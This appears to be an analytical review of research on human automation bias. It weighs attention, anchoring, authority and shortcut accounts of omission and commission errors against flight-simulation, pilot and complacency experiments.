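# Omission and Commission Errors as Tests of What Causes Automation Bias

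## The two errors and what each explanation predicts

People who monitor equipment or make diagnoses with an automated aid tend to do better when the aid is right and worse when it is wrong. They may miss a problem because the aid fails to report it, or go along with the aid when it reports a problem that does not exist or recommends the wrong response. Psychologists have studied both errors since the 1990s and still disagree about whether they come from one weakness or several.

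A task from the early work shows both errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes a simplified flight simulation for students. The student uses a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which needs constant attention. The rest of the screen holds four gauges, a map, and a panel where an automated monitoring aid announces events and recommends responses. When a gauge enters its red zone, the student has to press that gauge's button. Students know in advance that the gauges and the map are always right and that the aid is sometimes wrong.

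A student makes an omission error when a gauge moves into the red, the aid's panel stays blank, and the student keeps tracking the target without pressing anything until the gauge returns to a safe value ten seconds later. If the panel indicates that a gauge is in the red while the gauge itself, on the same screen, shows a normal reading, a student who presses the button makes a commission error.

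### Definitions

Automation bias means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. An omission error occurs when a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong prompt or recommendation although correct contrary information was available. (An omission error is not the "omission bias" of moral psychology, which is a preference for inaction.)

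An aid miss is the aid's failure to report a problem, and an aid false alarm is its report of a problem that doesn't exist. An aid miss only creates the opportunity for an omission error, since a student who is watching the gauge will press the button anyway.

An omission error is, by definition, a miss that happens because the aid did not report the event. People also overlook gauges when they have no aid, so showing that the aid caused the misses requires a control group that faces the same events without one. Skitka included such a group, and students with the aid missed far more of the events it left unreported than students without it. Her experiment has no such baseline for commission errors because, as she points out, people without an aid have no wrong directives to follow.

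### Why the obvious pairing may be wrong

The type of error does not by itself establish its cause. Omission errors seem to come from attention because the student who missed the gauge was not looking. Commission errors seem to come from judgement because the student who pressed the wrong button did look, but sided with the machine. If each type always had that cause, an experimenter could measure attention by counting omission errors and judgement by counting commission errors.

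The second student may never have looked at the gauge. Three different processes can end in the same button press. In a skipped check, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis", the person follows a prompt without looking at the information that would have shown it to be wrong. In discounting, the person sees and registers that information but gives it less weight than the aid's advice. In looking without seeing, the person looks at the gauge but does not take in the reading.

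Published definitions of commission errors differ in whether they cover both main routes to the error, skipping the check and discounting contrary evidence. Skitka's definition covers both, because it includes following a directive instead of verifying it and following it in spite of contrary indications. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes commission errors as acting on wrong suggestions without verifying them, which is a skipped check. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) defines them as following the aid in the face of more reliable indicators, which sounds more like discounting. Researchers who adopt either of the narrower definitions assume part of the answer before they run the experiment.

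Skitka argued that if commission errors come from skipped checks, then both omission and commission errors are failures of vigilance and have much the same psychology. If commission errors come from discounting, their psychology is different, because the aid is changing how people interpret evidence they already have. Her own tests with written scenarios favoured skipped checks. The idea that omission errors come from inattention and commission errors from anchoring or authority is therefore a hypothesis to test.

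Omission errors are not a pure measure of attention either. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the clinicians who decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. They describe three ways in which such an aid could lead a clinician to miss a cancer:

- The clinician searches the image less thoroughly.
- The clinician finds a suspicious feature, then treats the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall.
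- The clinician becomes less cautious in general, and recalls on an unmarked feature only when it looks worse than it would once have needed to.

Only the first is a failure to look.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is reduced attention and sampling, where sampling means looking at a source of information such as a gauge. The aid reports most events, so a glance at the gauges rarely turns up anything new, and each glance takes attention away from the joystick task. People therefore look less often, and when the aid misses an event, nobody is watching. This is usually called complacency, which implies a fault, because the word means monitoring an automated process less than its fallibility warrants. Alberdi and colleagues cite the contrary view of Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators know the aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it to save mental capacity for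 their other tasks. In both versions, people sensibly weigh the information they see, but they never see the information that contradicts the aid.

Anchoring works later in the process. A person who starts from a given answer tends to adjust it too little, even after seeing good reason to change it. Here the student does look at the gauge, but the aid has already supplied an answer, so the normal reading seems like a lag or a glitch. Anchoring explains commission errors well, but it explains omission errors poorly unless the student has come to read a blank panel as "all normal", because otherwise the panel supplies no answer to start from.

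Deference to authority also concerns weighing, but here the cause is the person's belief that the aid knows better. Alberdi and colleagues describe people comparing their trust in the tool with their trust in their own ability at that particular task, and giving up responsibility when they trust the tool more. They add that people may give up responsibility even without trusting the tool, much as members of a group make less effort when others share the work. This makes the account harder to define precisely, because the shift in responsibility no longer depends on believing that the aid is the better judge.

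Anchoring and authority are easy to confuse because in both, the person looks at the right information but follows the aid. Anchoring depends on the aid's answer coming first and should occur whatever the answer's source, whereas authority depends on the aid's reputation and should work even if its answer comes last.

The remaining explanation is that people use the aid's output as a general shortcut, to save the mental effort of searching for and weighing information. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information or to process the available information in complex ways. On this explanation, one habit produces both errors, so they should rise and fall together.

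Researchers also disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are one phenomenon or two. Romeo and Conti report that some researchers separate them by their cognitive and situational causes, while others see shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity, which is reasonable in a broad review but sets aside the distinction that researchers might be able to test using the two errors.

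Skitka also raised a fifth possible explanation, that people prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the flight task, the aid's wrong prompts usually called for action while the gauges usually implied doing nothing, so a student with this preference will make commission errors even without giving the aid special weight. In two of her written scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, she varied which source called for action, and people tended to favour that source whether it was the computer or the gauges. An experiment in which every wrong prompt calls for action cannot rule out a preference for action as the cause of commission errors.

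### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions that follow from each explanation in its plainest form, for four changes an experimenter can make.

| Explanation | Load rises | Expert label on the aid | Contrary evidence in plain view | Person has seen the aid fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced attention and sampling | Omission errors rise; commission errors rise only if they come from skipped checks | Little change in either, unless the label makes people look less | Omission errors fall; commission errors fall only if they come from skipped checks | People look more, so omission errors fall; commission errors fall only if they come from skipped checks |
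| Anchoring on the aid's answer | Commission errors rise, because moving away from an anchor takes effort; omission errors do not change | Little change in either | Commission errors persist; no prediction for omission errors | Commission errors fall a little at most; omission errors do not change |
| Deference to authority | Little change in either | Commission errors rise; omission errors rise only if people treat silence as the expert's verdict | Commission errors persist; omission errors persist only if people treat silence as a verdict | Commission errors fall as the aid loses standing; omission errors fall only if people treated silence as a verdict |
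| General shortcut | Both rise | Both rise, because the substitute looks better | Both fall, because checking costs almost nothing | Both fall |

Plain view is the most useful of the four changes for commission errors. People who have the contrary reading in front of them, and have shown that they took it in, can no longer skip the check. Any commission errors that remain need anchoring, authority or something similar to explain them. If the errors disappear, the result counts against anchoring and authority, but reduced attention and the general shortcut both remain possible. The expert label should raise commission errors sharply if people defer to authority and hardly at all if they are anchoring.

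The effect of cognitive load should also help test the explanations, but the evidence so far is mixed. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from aviation and medicine and concluded that automation bias is associated with the cognitive load of the decision. Earlier researchers had tied the bias to multitasking, but the review also found it when people had only a single task, typically a diagnosis in which checking the aid was complicated. Yet *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, found both omission and commission errors and no effect of task complexity or interruptions on either. This result is a problem for both the attention and shortcut accounts if those changes raised load, but it provides little evidence about any of the four explanations if the changes were too mild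 to raise it much.

Showing people the aid's failures does least to distinguish the explanations, since nearly all of them predict some improvement afterward. It is more useful when the experimenter controls which fault people see, because a miss gives them reason to doubt that all is well when the aid is silent, while a false alarm gives them reason to doubt its alerts.

### Dissociation and correlation

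Researchers can compare the two errors by looking for a dissociation. In a single dissociation, a manipulation changes one error but not the other. Skitka found an example when she trained some students by explaining both errors and how to avoid them. These students made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students given the usual instructions, but the training had no detectable effect on omission errors.

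That result is weaker evidence for two causes than it appears. About half of the participants in the experiment made no omission errors, so those errors had much less room to fall. A shared cause could produce the same result if one error responds more readily, or if the experiment measures it better.

A double dissociation, in which two manipulations each change a different error, is harder to explain away. Suppose the strength of the general shortcut, *s*, drives both errors, and neither error becomes rarer as *s* increases. An experimenter raises the load, and only omission errors increase. Starting again from the same conditions, she labels the aid as an expert, and only commission errors increase. Both manipulations must have increased *s*. Whichever increased it more should have increased both errors, because it raised *s* past the level at which the other had its effect. It did not,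 so *s* alone cannot explain the results.

The argument requires that both manipulations raise errors or both lower them. If one raises omission errors and the other lowers commission errors, a single *s* can still fit the results, provided that omission errors were already at their floor and commission errors at their ceiling. Even a clean double dissociation shows only that more than one process is involved. Load and labels might each affect a separate process while the two errors still share a third.

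Correlations across people are easier to collect than dissociations, but they don't establish that omission and commission errors share a cause. A bored or tired student will make more errors of both kinds whatever the mechanisms are. Trust could also produce the correlation through two different processes, by making a person look less often and by making them give more weight to what the aid recommends.

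Skitka's questionnaire data show how hard such figures are to interpret. Among 39 students who had the aid, those who believed it made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt it let them off-load responsibility. Both beliefs had a correlation of .44 with omission errors. The correlations with commission errors were .59 for the belief about accuracy and .66 for the one about responsibility. However, the students answered after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

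Skitka also found that students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −.35 for omission and −.44 for commission. (She describes the relation the other way round, with the students who thought the aid most reliable making the fewest errors, but the signs in her table do not support that.) Suspicion may protect people from errors, but the causation probably runs partly in the other direction, because a student who follows a wrong directive without checking never finds out that it was wrong and so reports fewer of them afterwards.

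A weak correlation between the two errors would not prove that they have different causes. Each student has only six opportunities to make each error, so the scores are noisy, and noise in both scores pulls the correlation towards zero even when the cause is the same.

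## Flight-task experiments that measured both errors

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, of NASA's Ames Research Center, published the main student experiment with the flight task in 1999. Each student who had the aid could make both errors in one session, so the results should give some idea of whether the same people tend to make both.

### The student experiment

Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid and half without. According to Skitka's report to NASA, they had two five-minute practice runs with feedback and then flew eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds each. The joystick task ran continuously, and the eight trials also included 100 events. In 56, a single gauge went into the red and the student had to press its button. In 22, three gauges went into the red together and the student had to press a reset button instead. The remaining 22 were waypoints, which appeared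 as coloured triangles on the map. When the aircraft's symbol passed one, the student had to press one of two radio buttons, depending on the triangle's colour.

The aid was right about 88 of the events. It failed to announce six, two of each kind, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students mostly remembered the instructions about which sources to trust. After the session, all the students with the aid remembered that the instruments were accurate, and only three out of 40 described the aid as completely reliable.

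Skitka scored omission errors more leniently than commission errors. A student made an omission error only by not responding at all, because Skitka took any button press, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed the event. A student made a commission error by following an incorrect directive from the aid.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka reports, one followed none of the wrong directives and nine followed all six.

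Despite these errors, the aid helped overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses for each group.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid left unannounced | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives the first and last rows. The two rows between them follow from her error counts, except for the right-hand cell of the lower one, which is the unaided students' total minus the other events.

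The discussion section and abstract of Skitka's report both give the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but a student who misses 2.44 of six events has responded to 59% of them. The totals also support 59%. The aided students' overall score exceeds their score on the other 88 events by 5.64 correct responses, which is exactly the sum of 3.56 correct responses to the unannounced events and 2.08 to the wrong prompts. The 65% is almost certainly the commission error rate (3.92 out of six), reported in the wrong place. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of the published article, gives the rates correctly, reporting that students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and that they followed 65% of the wrong prompts.

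The 3% also needs careful interpretation, because unaided students failed to respond correctly to about 18% of the 88 ordinary events, which for them were no different in kind from the six critical ones. The lenient scoring probably explains the difference, since it didn't count a wrong button on a critical event as an error, but the six critical events may also have been unusually easy to spot. The comparison between the groups holds either way, because both faced the same six events under the same scoring rule, but the 3% doesn't show that students without an aid monitor almost perfectly.

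### Was depending on the aid reasonable?

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events than they did without it, and about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid was at fault. On average, each fault therefore reduced correct responses roughly four times as much as each correct announcement increased them. At those rates, the aid would stop improving the total once it was at fault on about one event in five. It was at fault on only 12 in 100, so using it helped students overall.

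Unaided students noticed nearly all of the six critical events while doing the same joystick task without announcements. The aided students could presumably have noticed most of them too if they had kept checking, while still benefiting from the announcements. This supports calling their behaviour complacency.

It is less clear what the students attended to instead. If they looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked better than the unaided group, but Skitka found no significant difference. This result doesn't fit well with the view that operators depend on an imperfect aid to save capacity for their other tasks, but it doesn't refute that view, since extra attention may not have improved tracking.

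Students with the aid also did not report making less effort, but this is weak evidence against the idea that they were taking a shortcut. The questions on effort asked whether they had tried to improve their tracking and to respond faster to gauges and waypoints, not how hard they had worked at checking the aid. A student who responded to every prompt from the aid as fast as possible, without checking it, could truthfully have reported a great deal of effort.

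### Comparing the two error rates

If students checked the relevant instrument on a fixed share of events and always went by what they saw, the commission and omission error rates should be equal. The observed rates of 65% for commission errors and 41% for omission errors might therefore seem to show that wrong directives are more dangerous than silence, or that commission errors have an additional cause.

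But inattention alone can produce unequal rates. Suppose a student fails to look at an instrument 65% of the times she has a chance to. If she has one chance to check a directive before pressing, she will follow 65% of the wrong ones. A gauge in the red stays there for ten seconds, so she may have two chances to catch an unannounced event. She misses it only if she fails to look both times, which happens 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of the time, very close to the rate at which the students missed these events.

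The match does not show that this happened, since a different number of chances would fit a different pair of rates. Checking a directive takes one glance because it names the gauge concerned, whereas catching an unannounced event means watching four gauges and a map. Inattention should therefore produce fewer commission errors than omission errors. The general shortcut more easily explains why the reverse happened, because a student who takes the directive as a substitute for the gauge has no reason to look at the gauge. A preference for action would also explain it, since students usually went wrong on a directive by pressing a button and could make an omission error only by doing nothing.

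The omission error rate was 38 percentage points higher with the aid than in the no-aid control, and this difference shows how much the aid contributed. The control provides no such baseline for commission errors.

Judging roughly from the totals, the unaided students appear to have responded correctly almost every time on the six occasions when the aided students received wrong directives. So students rarely made these mistakes without a wrong directive. This is not very surprising, since the correct response on many of those occasions was to press nothing.

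The most important comparison is with a group that receives the same wrong prompts from another source, such as a colleague or a printed card. People might follow those prompts just as readily, in which case automation would have nothing special to do with the error. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to this comparison, in which 25% of pilots using traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. The large difference suggests that automation adds to errors of this kind. But besides having a different authority from paper, auto-sensing equipment does some of the checking, so pilots who have it get less practice at looking for themselves. The comparison therefore cannot separate deference to the equipment from skipped checks.

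### What the students believed about the aid

Deference to authority predicts that people who follow the aid think highly of it, but as a group, these students did not. The aid announced 94% of events, and they estimated 81%. By Skitka's count, 94% of its directives were correct, and they estimated 82%. Together, these estimates imply an aid that gets about a third of events wrong, far more than the real one did and well past the point at which it would stop being worth using.

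They also remembered that the gauges were never wrong. A student who believed both things and saw a normal gauge beside a directive to press its button had no good reason to follow the aid. The simplest explanation for the 65% is that students often didn't look at the gauges. This evidence for skipped checks is indirect and has two weaknesses. Students gave their estimates after the last trial, so some may have trusted the aid early on and lost faith later. Anchoring also doesn't depend on believing the aid is good, so a low opinion of the aid doesn't rule it out.

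If omission and commission errors share a cause, the same differences in students' beliefs should be associated with both. In Skitka's questionnaire, they mostly were. The general shortcut explains this most directly, because a student who leaves the job to the aid will neither watch the gauges while it is silent nor check them when it gives a directive. The pattern is evidence against a strict division in which beliefs about the aid affect commission errors and only workload or boredom affects omission errors.

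Skitka asked students to estimate separately how many events the aid missed and how many wrong directives it gave, which allows a slightly finer test. If students had one attitude to the aid's silence and another to its directives, their estimates of missed events should be related mainly to omission errors, and their estimates of wrong directives mainly to commission errors. Estimates of missed events correlated −.32 with omission errors and −.28 with commission errors, neither of which Skitka marks as significant. Estimates of wrong directives correlated −.35 with omission errors and −.44 with commission errors. Students' opinion of the directives was therefore related to their omission errors at least as closely as their opinion of the silences was, which looks more like one general attitude than two specific ones.

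However, these differences are too small to rely on. With 39 students, a correlation of .44 is compatible with a true value from about .14 to .66, and a correlation of −.35 with one from about −.60 to −.04. Every difference between the omission and commission columns is well within that uncertainty.

The students' answers also can't be separated from what they had just done. The aid made them more accurate on ordinary events. A student who pressed whenever the aid prompted her would have gained the most from it on those events and also followed the most wrong directives. If she then agreed that the aid had helped her to respond more accurately, she was describing the session correctly, but we can't tell from her answer why she hadn't checked. The questions on responsibility have the same problem, because asking whether the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints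 is close to asking whether the student had stopped watching them.

Skitka doesn't report the correlation between omission and commission errors for either this experiment or the later one with two-person crews, although she had both scores for every student with the aid.

The correlations she does give do not determine the missing one between omission and commission errors. If two scores have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). Handing over responsibility had correlations of .44 with omission errors and .66 with commission errors, so the missing correlation could be anywhere from −.38 to .96. It would be about .29 if handing over responsibility were the only thing connecting the two errors. But the reported correlations also allow for the possibility that the students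 who made the most omission errors made slightly fewer commission errors than the rest.

### Airline pilots and the false engine fire

Pilots might be expected to do better than students, who have no professional habit of cross-checking instruments and face no consequences for shutting down a simulated engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, in which the people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

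In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens have replaced most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both errors. According to Aviation Today, the route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

The best-known event was a false warning of an engine fire, displayed by the alerting system that shows the crew engine readings and warnings. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

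In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down. So they knew the rule, and their answers make it harder to defend the shutdowns as a sensible precaution against a rare disaster. The answers are also evidence against deference to authority as an explanation, at least if it means a belief that pilots would endorse, though people can defer in the moment to something they wouldn't defend later.

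The event still has the limitations of the student task. The message called for action, so a preference for action could have contributed to the error. And because nearly all the pilots made this commission error, we can't use it to find out whether those who made more omission errors were also more prone to it.

### The false memories

Many of the pilots justified shutting the engine down by citing cues that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that they "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire. She calls this phantom memory and notes that it also occurred in the later study of crews.

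Mosier's explanation depends on a distinction between two ways of judging a situation. A pilot estimating an obstacle's height through the window is trying to match the physical world, while a pilot checking whether the displays agree with each other and with what should be happening is looking for coherence. A fire message is incoherent when all the other readings are normal, and noticing that takes deliberate analysis. Mosier argues that experience can make this harder to notice, because pilots who have learned what a fire looks like on the instruments may perceive the whole pattern when only one part of it is present. She calls this false coherence.

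She interprets the reports as showing that the pilots saw what they expected to see, which is closest to looking without seeing. However, the pilots could have formed the same memories if they had skipped the check. A pilot could read the message, shut down the engine, and fill in the other usual signs of a fire only later, when someone asked why. In that case, the expectation would have distorted the pilot's memory without affecting perception, because the pilot never looked for the other signs.

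Discounting and anchoring fit the pilots' memories less well, because these pilots described evidence that was all consistent. A pilot who registered normal readings and overruled them ought to remember a conflict and explain why the message seemed more believable than the rest of the panel.

In a 2007 study, Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots conflicting information and found that they took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Pilots who notice a conflict therefore tend to investigate it. Time pressure made their search less thorough, so they missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The urgency of an engine fire may have cut short the search that would have exposed the false message.

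This evidence doesn't completely rule out discounting. Pilots who have shut down a healthy engine have a strong motive to remember good reasons for it, and some may have seen the normal readings, overruled them and later revised the story without meaning to. Their recollections are not reliable evidence of the order in which these things happened. The false memories therefore make it less likely that pilots deliberately trusted the message over the instruments, and more likely that the contrary information never properly registered. To distinguish pilots who never looked from those who looked and believed they saw signs of a fire, an experimenter would need to record which displays each pilot consulted before shutting the engine down and test what the pilot had taken in from them.

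## Missing what the aid does not report: attention and sampling

In the attentional account of omission errors, operators rarely find anything when they check the gauges while the aid is silent, so they shift their attention to other tasks and miss an event that the aid does not report.

Even people who know that the aid sometimes fails can gradually come to look less often, because failures are so rare that a single look hardly ever finds one.

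Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found some support for the step in which attention moves to other tasks. Twenty-four young adults did three tasks at once on one screen: tracking a target with a joystick, watching four meters for readings out of range, and keeping two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps. When a computer took over one of the other tasks, people tracked the target more accurately and responded faster to the meters, though these gains shrank with practice. People also supervised the computer only partly. The experimenters built small faults into the automated task and asked people afterwards which ones they had noticed. People reported 50% of the faults when the computer did the tracking, 40% when it watched the meters and 25% when it managed the fuel.

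### How often a person would have to look

A calculation shows how much less the students in the flight task might have looked at the gauges when they had the aid. It is only an illustration, because it infers their looks from their misses. Suppose that a student looks at a gauge at random times, at an average rate of *r* per second, and always responds after seeing it in the red. The gauge stays in the red for 10 seconds, so the chance that the student doesn't look at it in that time is exp(−10*r*).

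Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events. Setting exp(−10*r) equal to 0.41 implies that they looked about once every 11 seconds. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events, which implies that they looked about once every 3 seconds. On these assumptions, the aid cut the rate of looking to about a quarter.

That estimate depends heavily on the looks being random. A student who looks at perfectly regular intervals of *T* seconds, where *T* is more than 10, misses an event with probability 1 − 10/*T*. The same miss rates then correspond to a look every 17 seconds with the aid and every 10.3 seconds without it, so the rate of looking falls by only about two-fifths. The average rate could also have been well above one look every 11 seconds if some students hardly ever looked and others looked constantly.

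The figure for unaided students is also hard to take literally. A look at each of four gauges every 3 seconds would mean moving to a new gauge more than once a second while tracking a target. Either one glance took in several gauges, or students noticed the red from the corner of an eye. (Two of the six unannounced events were waypoints on the map, which the calculation treats as if they were gauges.)

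The rate of looking during silence can't predict commission errors, because a prompt names a gauge and gives the student a reason to look at it immediately. If prompts had no such effect, a student who looked at the gauge every 11 seconds on average and pressed its button two seconds after a prompt would have only a 16% chance of looking in between. She would follow 84% of the wrong directives, but the students followed 65%. Either the prompts drew some extra looks, or the students took nearly five seconds to press, long enough for random looks to lower the figure to 65%.

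### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor a computer less well when its reliability never changes. In two experiments, 40 people in all did the same three tasks over four 30-minute sessions, but this time the computer always monitored the meters. The 1992 report explains how the task worked in an experiment of the same design with 24 adults, probably the first of the two.

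Each meter had a pointer that normally hovered around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times every 10 minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the centre. If the computer detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that meter.

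Participants first practised all three tasks by hand, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because the computer would do the monitoring. They added that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

The computer's reliability was constant for one group. In every ten-minute block, it detected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

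In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught more. Parasuraman and colleagues report that this group caught more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

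The experimenters had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it and keep that attitude as long as the device behaves the same way. A computer whose reliability keeps changing should prevent the attitude from becoming fixed. This explanation is partly about belief, since it holds that people monitor poorly because they made up their minds about the computer too early.

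The constant group's detection stayed low, so the gap seems to have widened mainly because the variable group improved. The word "complacency" may therefore be misleading here, because it suggests that people start out careful and become lax.

Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught the computer's misses very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the computer was. This is good evidence that the omission errors came from competition for attention. If people had taken the green light as an expert's verdict that all was well, they should have kept missing faults when they had nothing else to do. However, a shifted pointer is easy to recognise. People might give more weight to the aid not reporting a problem when the evidence is ambiguous, as when a clinician looks at a faint shape on a mammogram.

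People could not make commission errors in this task. When the red light came on, the computer corrected the fault by itself and the response keys stopped working, so people had no prompt to follow. The experiments can therefore support an attentional explanation of omission errors, but they cannot show whether omission and commission errors share a cause.

### Did people look less than they should have?

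In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed events. A person with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes miss something. Moray and Inagaki argued that a miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy required. They also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on aviation safety, quotes their remark that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

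The flight task shows why the objection matters. The eight trials lasted about 67 minutes and contained 100 events. A student without the aid had to find all of them, one every 40 seconds, while a student with the aid had to find only the six that it failed to announce, one every 11 minutes.

A second illustration gives a rough idea of how many events such a student ought to miss. Let *v* be the value of catching an event, *c* the cost of a look, and *λ* the number of events per second that the student has to find for herself. Looking at rate *r* brings in *λv*(1 − exp(−10*r*)) per second and costs *cr*. The best rate is the one at which looking slightly more often would cost exactly as much as it gained. At that rate,

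exp(−10*r*) = *c* / (10*λv*).

The left-hand side is the chance of missing an event, so the best miss rate is inversely proportional to how often events occur. If the unaided students, who had 100 events to find and missed 3%, were looking at the best rate, the best miss rate for the students with 6 events to find would be 3% × 100/6 = 50%. Those students missed 41%, so by this standard they looked slightly more often than they needed to.

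But the students' beliefs about the aid weaken this defence. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, which would have left 19 for them to find. Given that belief, the optimal miss rate was about 16%. They may, however, have rated the aid more highly while they were using it.

The calculation also assumes that looking at the gauges interferes with other tasks. The students' tracking shows little sign of this, since the aid did not detectably improve it. If looking barely interfered, both groups should have looked often enough to miss almost nothing, and the aided students looked far too little.

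The complacency experiment raises the same problem. Parasuraman and colleagues found that the variable group caught more of the computer's misses than the constant group did. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management, and the variable group was no slower to respond to the faults it caught. The constant group could apparently have caught more of the misses without doing worse on the other tasks. This answers Moray and Inagaki's objection better than the miss rate alone does, although a small experiment could easily fail to detect a modest drop in performance on those tasks.

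*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a multi-task flight simulation, and uses them to calculate the best strategy. In this model, the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability, so people have no reason to look less often because the automation rarely fails. This conflicts with the illustration above, in which rare failures justify fewer looks. Whether people count as complacent therefore depends on the penalties a researcher assigns to looks and misses.

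The model gave mixed results when applied to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, which Moray and Inagaki would require before calling them complacent. Their monitoring also became more efficient over time. The article treats this improvement as inconsistent with complacency, and it does rule out a steady decline in monitoring. But these people could have started out monitoring badly and improved too slowly, which would also fit the constant group's persistently low detection in the 1992 report.

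Judging an aid only by how many unreported events its user catches can make a good aid look bad. Suppose one aid reports 90% of events and its user catches half of the rest, while another reports 70% and its user catches 80% of the rest. The first user is a much worse monitor, but the first pair catches 95% of events and the second pair 94%. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, cite a review of 22 studies in which Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that the joint performance of person and aid rose steadily with the aid's reliability. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse with the aid than with no automation.

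### Rare events without automation

A simpler explanation for many omission errors is that the missed events are rare. People miss a larger share of events when the events are rare, with or without automation. An aid that reports most events leaves few for its user to find alone, so the user might miss those because they are rare, and not because of how people treat machines.

The no-aid control in the flight task does not rule this out. Both groups faced the same six critical events, but the unaided students also had 94 others to find, which gave them regular reasons to look. A better control for rarity would be a group with no aid and only six events in 67 minutes. If that group also missed about 41%, the aid would have caused the errors only by making events rare. If it missed far fewer, the aid must have had another effect too, perhaps making people feel that monitoring was no longer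 their job.

The complacency experiment provides some evidence against rarity as a full explanation. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, one subgroup had to catch two faults every ten minutes and the other seven, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the subgroups. The variable-reliability group had to catch 4.5 on average and did better than the constant group. The researchers concluded that the rate of faults could not explain the variable group's advantage.

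This is a reasonable explanation of the variable group's advantage, but the experiment is weaker evidence about rarity in general. If the groups were equal in size, each constant subgroup had six people, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. Even the rarer faults came once every five minutes, about twice as often as the events that students with the aid had to find in the flight task.

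Rarity may matter more when aids are nearly perfect. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays for failures, over three sessions of about 100 minutes. The alarm system detected 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the failures. As its reliability increased, people caught fewer of the failures it missed and took longer to respond to them, and they did not improve with time on the task. Either the attentional account or rarity could explain this result, because a more reliable system leaves fewer events to find and also gives its user more reason to depend on it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the aid's reliability while keeping the number of unreported events the same, by adding events that the aid does report.

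### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether people with an aid look at the displays less, which a count of missed events can't. It can also test the attentional account's more specific prediction that people look most at the displays where the aid most often fails.

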